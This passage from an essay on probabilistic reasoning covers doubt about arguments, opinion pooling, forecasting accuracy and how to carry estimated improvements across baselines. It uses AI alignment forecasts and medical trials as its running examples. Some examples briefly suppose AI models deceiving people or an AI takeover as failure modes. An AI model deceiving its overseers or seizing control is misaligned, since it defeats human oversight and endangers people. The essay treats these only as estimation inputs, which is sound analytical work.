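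Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same arithmetic to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. A report may calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, but this figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

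An argument may put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster happens, the argument was almost certainly flawed.

One in a thousand is a modest allowance for error. Ord and his colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Longer arguments offer more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used about 30 steps to put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error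 at each step, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Every step must be correct for the argument to be sound, so the probabilities of the steps are multiplied before the doubt about the whole argument enters the sum. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the alternative.

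Ord and colleagues wrote about disasters, but their formula applies equally well to alignment success. Suppose an argument gives success a one-in-a-million chance. A reader who thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and who would give alignment a 20% chance in that case, should estimate 2%. Doubt raises the estimate because it was so close to zero. Ord and colleagues note that doubt likewise lowers estimates close to one. An optimist whose argument gives 99.9%, but who thinks it has a 5% chance of being unsound and would say 50% in that case, should estimate 97.4%. Doubt about an argument that gives 10% may hardly change the estimate.

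The hardest term to estimate is the probability of the event if the argument is unsound. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a critic who finds a flaw in the case for pessimism hasn't shown that alignment is likely. And if the pessimist has already raised a far lower estimate to 1% to allow for being wrong, a listener who makes the same allowance again counts it twice.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces doubt if it could still hold when the first fails. CERN's safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence: theory implies that any tiny black holes would decay; if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they could, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and his colleagues still thought the case needed more work but considered it much stronger than any of its parts.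 Two arguments for pessimism that rely on the same picture of how AI systems learn would reduce doubt less, because one mistake could defeat both.

The correction could also be wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right and a 10% chance that the corrected estimate of one in a million is right. The weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

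### Two estimates of the same chance

One person can hold several models that give different probabilities, and people can also disagree with each other. Suppose one researcher gives alignment success with current methods a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. Combining such estimates is known in the literature as opinion pooling, and a third person who respects both researchers has at least three ways to do it.

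Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities, which is 25.5%. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds, and gives 9.1%. Multiplicative pooling treats each opinion as a report of evidence. It works out how far each researcher has moved from a shared starting point, the prior, and applies both movements to that prior. For two people,

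pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / prior odds.

If two people who now say 50% and 1% both began at 50%, the first has found no net evidence either way, so the pooled estimate is the second's 1%. If both began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the first has found evidence of 9 to 1 in favour and the second has found evidence of 11 to 1 against. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives odds of 1 to 11, or 8.3%.

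Replacing the pessimist's 1% with 0.01% shows how sensitive each rule is to an extreme opinion.

| Rule | 1% and 50% | 0.01% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| Multiplicative, from a 50% prior | 1% | 0.01% |
| Multiplicative, from a 10% prior | 8.3% | 0.09% |

The pessimist's estimate is now a hundredth of its earlier value. The average of probabilities hardly changes, the geometric mean falls to about a ninth of its earlier value, and the multiplicative answers fall to about a hundredth. Whether the average responds too little or the others respond too much depends on why the pessimist chose such a low number.

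### Which rule fits which disagreement

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, choose a pooling rule based on the information behind the opinions. If everyone has the same evidence and differs only in how they interpret it, geometric pooling is appropriate. If each person has private evidence, apart from some shared background, multiplicative pooling is appropriate. They defend linear pooling only as a fair procedure for representing a group, and deny that it makes good use of what the members know.

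They argue for geometric pooling partly because the order of pooling and learning shouldn't matter. Suppose both researchers learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their estimates become 2% and 67%, which average 34%. Averaging first gives 25.5%, which the same result raises to 41%. Geometric pooling gives 16.7% in either order. If order matters, someone who controls when the group hears the result can influence its opinion.

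When researchers have private evidence, the prior can matter more than their opinions. If two researchers both say 2%, the averages are also 2%. But if both started from 1% and each found separate encouraging evidence, the pooled probability should be about 4%. If both started from 10% and each found separate discouraging evidence, it should be about 0.4%. Dietrich and List accept that the pooled probability can lie outside the range of individual opinions, because the group has more evidence than any member. They also warn against multiplying when the private evidence overlaps. Alignment researchers who read the same papers and discuss them share much of their evidence, so treating each one's pessimism as new evidence would count the same papers many times.

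*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a reason beyond fairness for using the ordinary average. If exactly one of several experts is right, and the listener has no idea which, the correct probability is the average of theirs. This is the same mixture as before, with experts in place of models. It also answers the objection that averaging before updating gives a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose the new result had an 80% chance of appearing if alignment succeeds and 40% if it fails. The researcher at 50% gave it a 60% chance and the researcher at 1% gave it about 40%, so the result is also evidence about which of them to trust. Their weights move from half each to about 60% and 40%, and the weighted average of their revised estimates is 41%, the same as averaging first. The averages differed earlier only because the weights were kept fixed.

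The essay also objects that averaging log-odds can break the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives sum to one. In its example, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for every outcome, which leaves 2.5% unaccounted for. Replies to the essay suggest rescaling the figures to sum to one, and the geometric pooling that Dietrich and List describe includes this step. But rescaling makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides the alternatives. For example, the two researchers might also say how alignment would fail if it did. The pessimist gives 90% to a first kind of failure and 9% to a second, while the other researcher gives 5% and 45%. Pooling the three outcomes and rescaling raises the probability of success from 9.1% to 14.6%, although neither researcher has changed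 their mind about success. The ordinary average stays at 25.5% no matter how failure is divided.

Choosing which average to use requires knowing what the estimates are based on, as an exchange under the essay shows. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about 1%. Anyone who bets on that average will lose money, so the tenth person should be ignored. Now suppose the ten are estimating the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess one in a hundred million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the tenth person should be trusted over the others, even if all ten estimates are the same as in the lottery example.

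### What forecasting records show

Researchers can test the rules on questions from forecasting tournaments whose outcomes are now known. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared them on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters had answered. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the average probability or the median, and a version that pushed the pooled probability further towards 0% or 100% was the most accurate.

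An analysis of 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ranked the averages in the same order. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the average probability 0.122. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the average probability 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy about twice as much as switching from the average probability to the geometric mean.

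Extremising means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability further from 50%. It makes sense if each forecaster has some private evidence, because each opinion then reflects only part of the group's evidence for moving away from the prior. For two people with a prior of 50%, squaring the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to multiplicative pooling, and powers between 1 and 2 give intermediate results. A power of 1.5 takes the pooled estimate for 1% and 50% from 9.1% to 3.1%. The right power depends on the forecasters. Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years could overshoot later. Moving the estimate away from 50% also makes little sense when the group's shared prior was far below 50%.

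Theory and simulation give the geometric mean some further support. *Support for geometric pooling* examines whether a pooled opinion could be the one a Bayesian would reach after hearing everyone's view. Geometric pooling does better than linear pooling on this test, even without assuming a common prior. In a simulation described under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, experts watch the same process but stop at different random times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log-odds does better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

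It is unclear how well this evidence applies to alignment. Tournament questions resolve within months or years, and extreme forecasts on them often come from people with better information. Nobody has a comparable track record on one-off events of this size, where an extreme figure may come from a long argument with an unnoticed flaw. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.01% differ by only 0.0001, although the first probability is a hundred times the second.

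### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, objects to making the geometric mean the default, because the right average depends on what someone will do with it. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with an unknown probability, which two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble has an expected value of about 25 if we use the arithmetic mean of their estimates (about 5%), which makes it the better choice, but only about 5 if we use the geometric mean (about 1%).

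If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that the gamble would be worth less than 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger. If an expert said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero and the gamble would be worthless at any prize. Ord finds this plainly wrong when another expert, who may be right, gives a 10% chance of winning. In such cases he treats the experts as a mixture, assuming that one of their estimates is the true probability and that each is equally likely to be correct.

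His other example shows that averaging probabilities can fail too. One expert puts an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. If a decision depends on how long the institution will last, Ord would average the lifetimes and get 505 years. Converting the average annual probability into a lifetime gives about 20 years, and converting the geometric mean of the probabilities gives about 100. The safe course is to calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate and then average the results.

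A card puzzle from Ord shows that no formula for combining probability estimates works in every case. Three people receive a jack, a queen and a king, one each, and the king wins. The first two look only at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that the third person will win. Neither can have the king, since whoever held it would have said 0%, so the third person is certain to win. No one could work this out from the two estimates alone, because it depends on how the forecasters arrived at them.

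In reply, supporters of the geometric mean granted that the ordinary average suits models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and kept the geometric mean for experts who have already weighed all the considerations they know of. This division is sensible, but applying it requires judging, for each pair of opinions, which are model outputs and which are overall opinions. A researcher who says 0.01% because one particular argument implies it is reporting a model's output. That estimate deserves less influence than an overall opinion of 0.01% from a researcher who has allowed for the chance that the argument is wrong.

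### Averaging in *Dissolving AI Risk*

This choice made a sixfold difference to the estimate in *Dissolving AI Risk*. The essay surveyed people on the probability of each step towards a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, and combined their answers into a large number of synthetic forecasts. The geometric mean of odds across those forecasts was about 1.6%, which the essay presented as its headline figure, while the ordinary average was 9.65%. The essay also concluded that we have about a one-in-three chance of living in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance of living in one where it is above 35%.

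One critic argued that anyone who interprets the results as possible worlds has to use the ordinary average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone flips a coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The probability that the second coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 50% because the two cases are mirror images, but it gives the wrong answer when they aren't. For example, if the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the true chance of winning is 25%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about a 9% chance of winning, which would lead someone to refuse the bet.

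The critic proposed pooling people's estimates of each step with geometric means, then taking an ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty about the world. The author answered that no single principle favoured either average and that the essay was mainly about the whole distribution, which any average hides. Both agreed that distributions deserve attention, but the critic has the better case on the headline figure. If the spread in the survey represents different ways the world might be, the overall probability is an ordinary average across those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If the spread represents people interpreting the same evidence differently, geometric pooling is defensible, but then the spread describes the respondents and no longer supports the claim of a one-in-three chance of living in a low-risk world.

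The critic also pointed out that the same probability can come from many distributions. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. Someone about to draw a ball from an urn faces the same danger in each case. The distribution matters for a decision only when it separates circumstances people can change from those they can't, or when people can find out which case they are in before acting.

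### When adding noisy probabilities works

People often add probabilities where probability theory requires multiplying. Juslin, Nilsson and Winman (2009) used computer simulations to test whether this is always a mistake. The simulated judge knew the component probabilities only approximately, as people do when they learn from a few cases, and combined them into one estimate either by following probability theory or by taking a weighted sum. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) summarise the simulations as showing that adding is often as accurate as following probability theory when the information is noisy, as with small samples.

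A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a plan has two independent requirements, whose true probabilities are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A judge sees each requirement tested a few times and uses the share of successes as an estimate. The judge can then estimate the plan's chance of success by multiplying the two shares, or by averaging them and subtracting 25 percentage points, which is the best weighted sum for this range. After three tests of each requirement, the typical error is about 20 points for the product and 19 for the sum. After ten tests, it is about 11 points for the product and 12 for the sum. The sum is the wrong formula, but it magnifies errors in the inputs less, so it is more accurate when the judge has seen no more than four tests of each requirement.

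The result doesn't carry over to small probabilities. Two independent requirements at 2% have a joint probability of 0.04%. The weighted sum that worked well in the example gives minus 23%, and a plain average gives 2%, which is 50 times too high. An additive rule works only over the range its weights were chosen for. A mistake of two points barely matters in simulations that measure error in percentage points, but it is critical for someone deciding whether a chance is 0.04% or 2%. Noise in the estimates therefore doesn't justify adding 25 percentage points to a 1% baseline.

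Experiments suggest that people add in these cases too. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* tested whether adding or multiplying better fitted participants' estimates of joint probabilities. Most participants seemed to use a weighted average, which made their estimates systematically too high. The share whose answers fitted multiplication better rose from 26% in the first block of trials to 38% in the second. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* offers the same explanation for base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how common something is. People seem to add up the base rate and the test's rates of correct and false alarms, with weights that change from one problem to the next, when they should multiply the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. For the safety test described earlier, averaging a 1% baseline with a 90% pass rate gives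 about 45%, but the result justifies only 1.5%.

Juslin and his colleagues inferred that people would reason better if problems were stated in logarithms, because their inclination to add would then give the correct answer. In bits of log odds, a 1% chance of success is about −6.6 and a 26% chance is about −1.5. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 adds about 0.6 bits, so it is easy to see that one such result covers little of the distance between them.

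## Carrying an estimated improvement to a different baseline

A piece of evidence has the same likelihood ratio for an optimist and a pessimist, so it multiplies their odds by the same amount. A research programme changes the world, and no comparable rule determines how much it should change each person's estimate. Suppose an optimist who gives alignment a 50% chance thinks a programme would raise it to 75%. A pessimist who gives alignment a 1% chance accepts what the optimist says about the programme but remains pessimistic about everything else. The pessimist's new estimate depends on which measure of the improvement stays the same.

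| What stays the same | Value from 50% to 75% | Result from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 25 | 26% |
| Success ratio | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Odds ratio | 3 | 2.9% |
| Failure ratio | 0.5 | 50.5% |

The highest result is about 34 times the lowest. No scale is always the cautious choice, because the order changes when a pessimist's estimate is applied to an optimist's baseline. If the pessimist thinks another programme would double the chance from 1% to 2%, an optimist at 50% who keeps the success ratio gets 100%. Keeping the odds ratio gives about 67%, the percentage points 51%, and the failure ratio 50.5%.

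### A mechanism for each scale

As with the inspection tool described earlier, strengthening a requirement that is independent of the others multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, whatever the chance of meeting the others. Suppose the programme raises the chance that people detect a model's deception from two-thirds to 100%. If the optimist thinks there is a 75% chance that all the remaining requirements are met and the pessimist thinks there is a 1.5% chance, the optimist's estimate of success rises from 50% to 75% and the pessimist's rises from 1% to 1.5%.

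This calculation assumes that the two agree about detecting deception and disagree about everything else. They might instead agree that the remaining requirements have a 75% chance, while the pessimist gives detection only a 1.3% chance. The pessimist's baseline is still about 1%, but a programme that makes detection certain raises it to 75%. The pessimist therefore needs to know which belief produced the 1% before using the optimist's ratio. Research that solves the problem behind someone's pessimism can be worth far more by that person's estimates than by an optimist's.

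The failure ratio stays the same across baselines if the programme prevents failure in a fixed share of the worlds that would have failed. A new route with an independent 50% chance of working does this, halving both the optimist's 50% chance of failure and the pessimist's 99%. The pessimist's figures for a ten-year pause fit this pattern, since a new design with a 50% chance of working would raise a 1% baseline to 50.5%, and a 50% baseline to 75%, if the two plans are independent. The pessimist's "1% to 50%" and the advocate's "50% to 75%" could therefore describe the same research, but the advocate's "1% to 26%" could not.

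The new route won't be independent if the pessimist's 1% reflects a belief that alignment is too hard for any method. The optimist's 50% chance for the route depends on the optimist's view of how hard alignment is, so the pessimist shouldn't adopt that number without sharing that view.

The programme adds the same number of percentage points at any baseline if it opens a route that works in a fixed share of all worlds, none of which would have succeeded anyway. The higher the baseline, the larger the share of failures the programme must prevent to produce that gain. At a 75% baseline, a 25-point gain would require preventing all of them. Two people with different baselines who expect the same gain in points therefore disagree about how effective the programme is against the remaining failures.

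### Does a young field make research additive?

The pause advocate thought ten more years would add 25 points at either baseline because researchers have done so little work on alignment. That may mean many easy discoveries remain, which is a reason to expect a large gain. But a large gain could just as well take the form of a low failure ratio or a high odds ratio, so the lack of past work is not a reason to expect the same number of points from every baseline.

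The advocate's figures do fit one model, which divides the possible worlds into those where alignment succeeds without the pause, those where it succeeds only with the extra ten years, and those where ten years isn't enough.

| Baseline | Succeeds without the pause | Needs the ten years | Fails even with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The exception holds only if "so little work done" means that the field's inexperience fixes the middle column at 25% regardless of what someone believes about the other two. This is possible but unlikely. Someone who thinks alignment fails without a pause in 99% of worlds usually thinks the problem is very hard, and ten years of work are less likely to solve a very hard problem. If they expect ten years to rescue only 5% of worlds, the chance of success rises from 1% to 6%. That is still a sixfold improvement, and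 the field's youth is a good reason to take it seriously.

### Why the odds ratio might stay the same

A simple model of research makes the odds ratio the right measure to carry over. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold *T*. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, so let *m* be its expected value and let the actual quality vary around *m*. Assume that it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are fatter than those of the normal distribution, and let *s* measure its spread. The probability that the quality exceeds the threshold is then

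P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*m* − *T*) / *s*)).

Dividing this by the probability of failure gives odds of exp((*m* − *T*) / *s*), and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds = (*m* − *T*) / *s*.

If a programme raises the expected quality by *d*, the log-odds rise by *d*/*s*. This increase doesn't depend on the threshold, so people who disagree only about how good the research has to be should expect the same gain in log-odds.

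The optimist, at 50%, expects quality to be exactly at the threshold. Raising the chance to 75% takes an improvement of about 1.1 times *s*. The pessimist expects quality to be 4.6 times *s* below the threshold. The same improvement reduces that gap to 3.5 times *s*, which gives a 2.9% chance.

The two must also agree about the spread and about how much the programme would improve quality. If the pessimist's spread is half as large, the same improvement multiplies the pessimist's odds by 9 and raises their chance of success to 8.3%. A pessimist who is more certain about how good the research will be should therefore expect a larger relative gain from improving it.

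Log-odds also help people with very different baselines discuss the same advance. Suppose a breakthrough raises one person's estimate of success from 80% to 90% and another's from 1% to 2%. The first person's estimate of the risk of failure has halved, while the second's has fallen by only about 1%, so they may seem to disagree about the breakthrough. But their odds of success have risen by factors of 2.25 and 2.02, or roughly one bit each, so they agree about how much the breakthrough helps even though they disagree about how much more is needed.

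To illustrate the distinction, suppose you are trying to open a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has, and you learn that the first digit is 3. If each dial has ten digits, this gives you about 3.3 bits of information and makes a random guess ten times as likely to work, however many dials there are. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials needs about 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten needs about 29.9, but they agree on the progress so far.

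Strictly, though, each digit found multiplies the probability of opening the lock by the same factor, not the odds, because every dial must be correct. The success ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal while success is improbable, but they differ greatly at the last dial, where finding the digit raises the chance from 10% to 100%. The success ratio is still 10, but the odds become infinite.

### Thinner and fatter tails

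The threshold model gives a constant odds ratio only because it assumes a logistic distribution. The table varies the distribution and keeps the rest of the model the same. In every row, the programme improves quality by just enough to raise a 50% baseline to 75%. The last column shows how many improvements of that size would raise a 1% baseline to 50%.

| Distribution of research quality | Result from 1% | Result from 0.01% | Improvements needed from 1% to 50% |
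|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no tails | 26% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Normal | 4.9% | 0.12% | 3.4 |
| Logistic | 2.9% | 0.03% | 4.2 |
| Cauchy, with very fat tails | 1.03% | 0.01% | 31.8 |

A flat distribution makes every level of quality within a fixed range equally likely and rules out anything outside it. This reproduces the advocate's constant gain of 25 points, but only if there is a sharp upper limit on how good the research could be and the pessimist's threshold is just below it. With a normal distribution, large surprises are so improbable that even a 1% chance of success means the threshold is fairly near, so a moderate improvement helps a lot. With very fat tails, a 1% chance can mean that success depends on an enormous surprise, in which case a moderate improvement makes almost no difference.

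The tails matter because two pessimists can both estimate a 1% chance of success for different reasons. One may have a definite picture of the problem and think researchers will fall somewhat short. The other may think the research will fail completely but allow a 1% chance that this whole view is wrong. Better research raises the first pessimist's estimate much more than the second's.

A mixture of models can produce the same effect even if each model has a constant odds ratio. The earlier mixture put 95% weight on a 0.1% chance and 5% on a 30% chance. A programme that triples the odds under each model raises those chances to 0.3% and 56%. The overall probability rises from 1.6% to 3.1%, so the odds only about double.

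The optimist's 50% can also be an average of very different cases. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of success, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Their overall estimate is 50%, but tripling the odds in both cases raises it only to 51.3%. An odds ratio taken from one person's overall estimate therefore can't safely be applied to another's without knowing which cases the estimates average over.

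### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky makes the informal case for log-odds in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue on computer security (MIRI, 2017). Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that trade goods in poor countries, but the head of the project doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, and argues that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

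Coral answers that distances on the way to success are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". She puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against success. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Reaching Amber's 10% would require improving the odds about 111,000-fold. For a project that started with a 15% chance, Coral thinks it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise 15% to about 47%.

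The curve in the title is the S-shaped graph of probability against log-odds. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%, where a small gain in log-odds adds about 25 times as many percentage points as it does at 1%. Some people go further and treat log-odds as the thing to maximise. Whether to do that is a question about how to make decisions, and the curve alone isn't enough to settle it.

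Coral says success probabilities often follow such a curve but gives no data for this. She despairs for a more specific reason, which is that a secure system needs someone with deep security expertise near the top of the company, and an outside adviser can't make up for the lack of one. Other improvements do little without such a person. When Amber asks what to do, Coral suggests starting a different drone project under someone who is unusually good at security, though she doubts Amber could find such a person. The new project's chance of success wouldn't depend on how hopeless the first one was, so the fivefold multiplication describes advice to a failing project, not every possible action.

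A more hopeful view is that the curve is right but humanity isn't at the bottom of it. AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to align with simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others. Developers could then put large numbers of aligned systems to work on safety research. On this view, humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Avoiding a takeover isn't quite the same as alignment success, but the arithmetic is similar. Tripling the odds raises a 10% chance to 25%, a gain of 15 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points from a 1% baseline. Two people who use the same scale and agree about a programme's effect can therefore still disagree about whether ordinary improvements are worth much.

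### What medicine found

Doctors face a similar problem when a trial has measured a treatment's effect in people whose risk differs from their patient's. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that standard guidelines recommend multiplying the patient's baseline risk by the relative risk from the trial. The relative risk is usually calculated for the bad outcome, so it corresponds to the failure ratio.

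This choice can change a medical decision. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) discusses an Israeli study which found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, this ratio gives a 3.2% risk after vaccination. The study's data also imply that the vaccine multiplied the chance of avoiding myocarditis by 0.999973. Applying that ratio to the patient's 99% chance of avoiding it gives a risk of about 1.003%. A doctor might advise against the vaccine at a risk of 3.2%, but an increase from 1% to 1.003% would hardly affect the advice.

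Medicine has thousands of trials that can be used to check how stable each measure is. Deeks's *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002) compared the measures across 551 systematic reviews. On average, risk ratios and odds ratios were more consistent between trials than differences in percentage points, and neither ratio was more consistent than the other. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, treatments that prevent a bad outcome gave the greatest absolute benefit where that outcome was most common, as a constant failure ratio predicts.

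A much larger comparison reached a similar result. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses and estimated how much of the variation between trials was real rather than due to chance. About 48% of the meta-analyses showed no real variation in percentage points, compared with about 56% for either ratio. They cite Deeks and *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis* (2000), a study of 125 meta-analyses by Engels and colleagues, for the older view that percentage points vary more. But they also cite a 2015 challenge to that view, and note that the standard test is expected to detect variation in percentage points more often than in odds ratios. Their own measure has weaknesses, especially when trials are few or outcomes are rare, so they present the result only as supporting evidence.

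Even the ratios don't always stay constant across baselines. *An empirical study of the effect of the control rate* (Schmid et al., 1998) examined whether the rate of the outcome among untreated patients predicts how well a treatment works. A grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, reports that this rate was significantly correlated with the odds ratio in 15% of 115 meta-analyses. The odds ratio may have varied with the rate in the others too, since a small set of trials can easily miss a real relationship.

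Often the data can't show which ratio is more stable. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair-wise meta-analysis* analysed 508 meta-analyses of deaths from any cause twice, once counting deaths and once counting survivors. In 62% of them, the estimated inconsistency between trials was zero both times. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* shows that this choice can still change which group of patients seems to benefit more. It also proves that if one group benefits more by both the ratio of deaths and the ratio of survivors, it also benefits more by the odds ratio and the difference in percentage points. Similarly, for alignment, going from a 10% to a 30% chance of success is a greater improvement than going from 50% to 55% by both the success ratio and the failure ratio, so the choice among these four measures doesn't affect which improvement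 is greater.

### Choosing a measure by its mechanism

Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, proposed in 1958 that doctors choose the measure according to whether a treatment helps or harms. A vaccine can't benefit someone who would have stayed healthy anyway, so Sheps measured its benefit as a share of the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Harmful exposures such as smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so she measured their harm as a share of those people. Under her approach, the failure ratio is constant for a beneficial treatment and the success ratio is constant for a harmful one.

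Huitfeldt and colleagues support this rule with a causal model in which a hidden feature of each person, such as a gene or the strain of an infection, determines whether a treatment affects them. The feature can work in four ways, which correspond to opening a route, closing a route, adding a requirement and removing a requirement.

| Effect of the treatment | Medical example | What stays the same |
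|---|---|---|
| Opens a route to success | The drug always prevents the illness in people infected with a certain strain | Failure ratio |
| Removes a requirement | People infected with a certain strain always become ill unless they take the drug | Success ratio |
| Adds a requirement | Carriers of a certain gene always react badly to the drug | Success ratio |
| Closes a route to success | Carriers of a certain gene can't have a bad reaction unless they take the drug | Failure ratio |

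The measure is the same in two groups only if the feature is equally common in both and independent of baseline risk, and if the treatment never helps some people while harming others. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these strong assumptions. They expect most treatments to involve more than one mechanism and suggest using the measure that fits the main mechanism.

For beneficial treatments, Huitfeldt and colleagues usually favour opening a route over removing a requirement. Untreated patients would be certain to become ill only if their own immune systems were irrelevant, which is rarely true. Evolution may help explain this. A trait that matters only when someone takes penicillin made no difference to ancestors who never encountered the drug, so it could survive in the population, whereas a trait that made illness or health certain in everyone without the drug would have been under strong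 selection.

Applied to alignment, Sheps's rule would favour the failure ratio and give the pessimist 50.5%. But the biological argument for the rule doesn't apply to AI. Many pessimists believe that failure is almost certain unless researchers solve a particular problem, the kind of claim that Huitfeldt and colleagues find implausible in medicine. AI development has no equivalent of the immune system and no long history of natural selection that would give a reason to reject that belief.

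Huitfeldt and colleagues don't extend their preference for the failure ratio to deaths from any cause, because no treatment can by itself prevent every kind of death. Alignment can also fail for many reasons. A programme that prevents deception but does nothing about bad generalisation from training is like a drug for one disease, so applying its failure ratio to a different baseline would exaggerate its effect on the overall chance of success.

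### The dispute over odds ratios

Statisticians often like odds ratios because they never produce impossible probabilities and give consistent answers whether one counts successes or failures. Doi and colleagues claimed in 2020 that the odds ratio is also independent of baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues reply that giving groups the same mix of people who respond to a treatment cannot make it so. They consider two groups matched in this way and the larger group made by combining them. If the matching kept the odds ratio the same in all three, either the treatment would have no effect or the groups would already have the same baseline risk. In either case, every other measure would be constant too.

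The reason is that odds ratios don't average in the ordinary way. In the mixture of models, for example, tripling the odds on each model only doubled the overall odds. The proof doesn't refute the threshold argument, because in that argument the share of worlds a programme rescues varies with the baseline, and so does the share of failing worlds it rescues. The programme rescues worlds where research would have fallen just short of the threshold, and these are 25% of all worlds for the optimist but only 1.9% for the pessimist.

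Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) propose a medical model much like this one in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*. They argue that doctors assume constant risk ratios or constant odds ratios for purely empirical reasons, and they derive a curve relating the two risks from standard models of how a drug's effect depends on its dose. On their curve, patients at moderate risk gain more from treatment than those at low or high risk, just as a programme in the threshold model adds the most percentage points near the middle.

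### Why the medical evidence doesn't settle the question

Groups of patients with different baselines have different risks, whereas an optimist and a pessimist about alignment are describing the same world, and at least one of them is wrong. How a programme's estimated effect varies with the baseline therefore depends on how each person's beliefs about the programme relate to the beliefs behind their baseline. No trial can compare a world with a 1% chance of success to one with a 50% chance, and the average behaviour of thousands of drugs is little help in working out which beliefs led someone to 1%.

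The finding that risk ratios and odds ratios are equally stable also gives less guidance than it seems to. When failure is rare, as many bad outcomes are in medicine, the odds ratio for success is close to the inverse of the failure ratio, so it matters little which one is used. At a 1% chance of alignment success, the odds ratio is close to the success ratio instead. Applying the odds ratio then gives 2.9%, while applying the failure ratio gives 50.5%.

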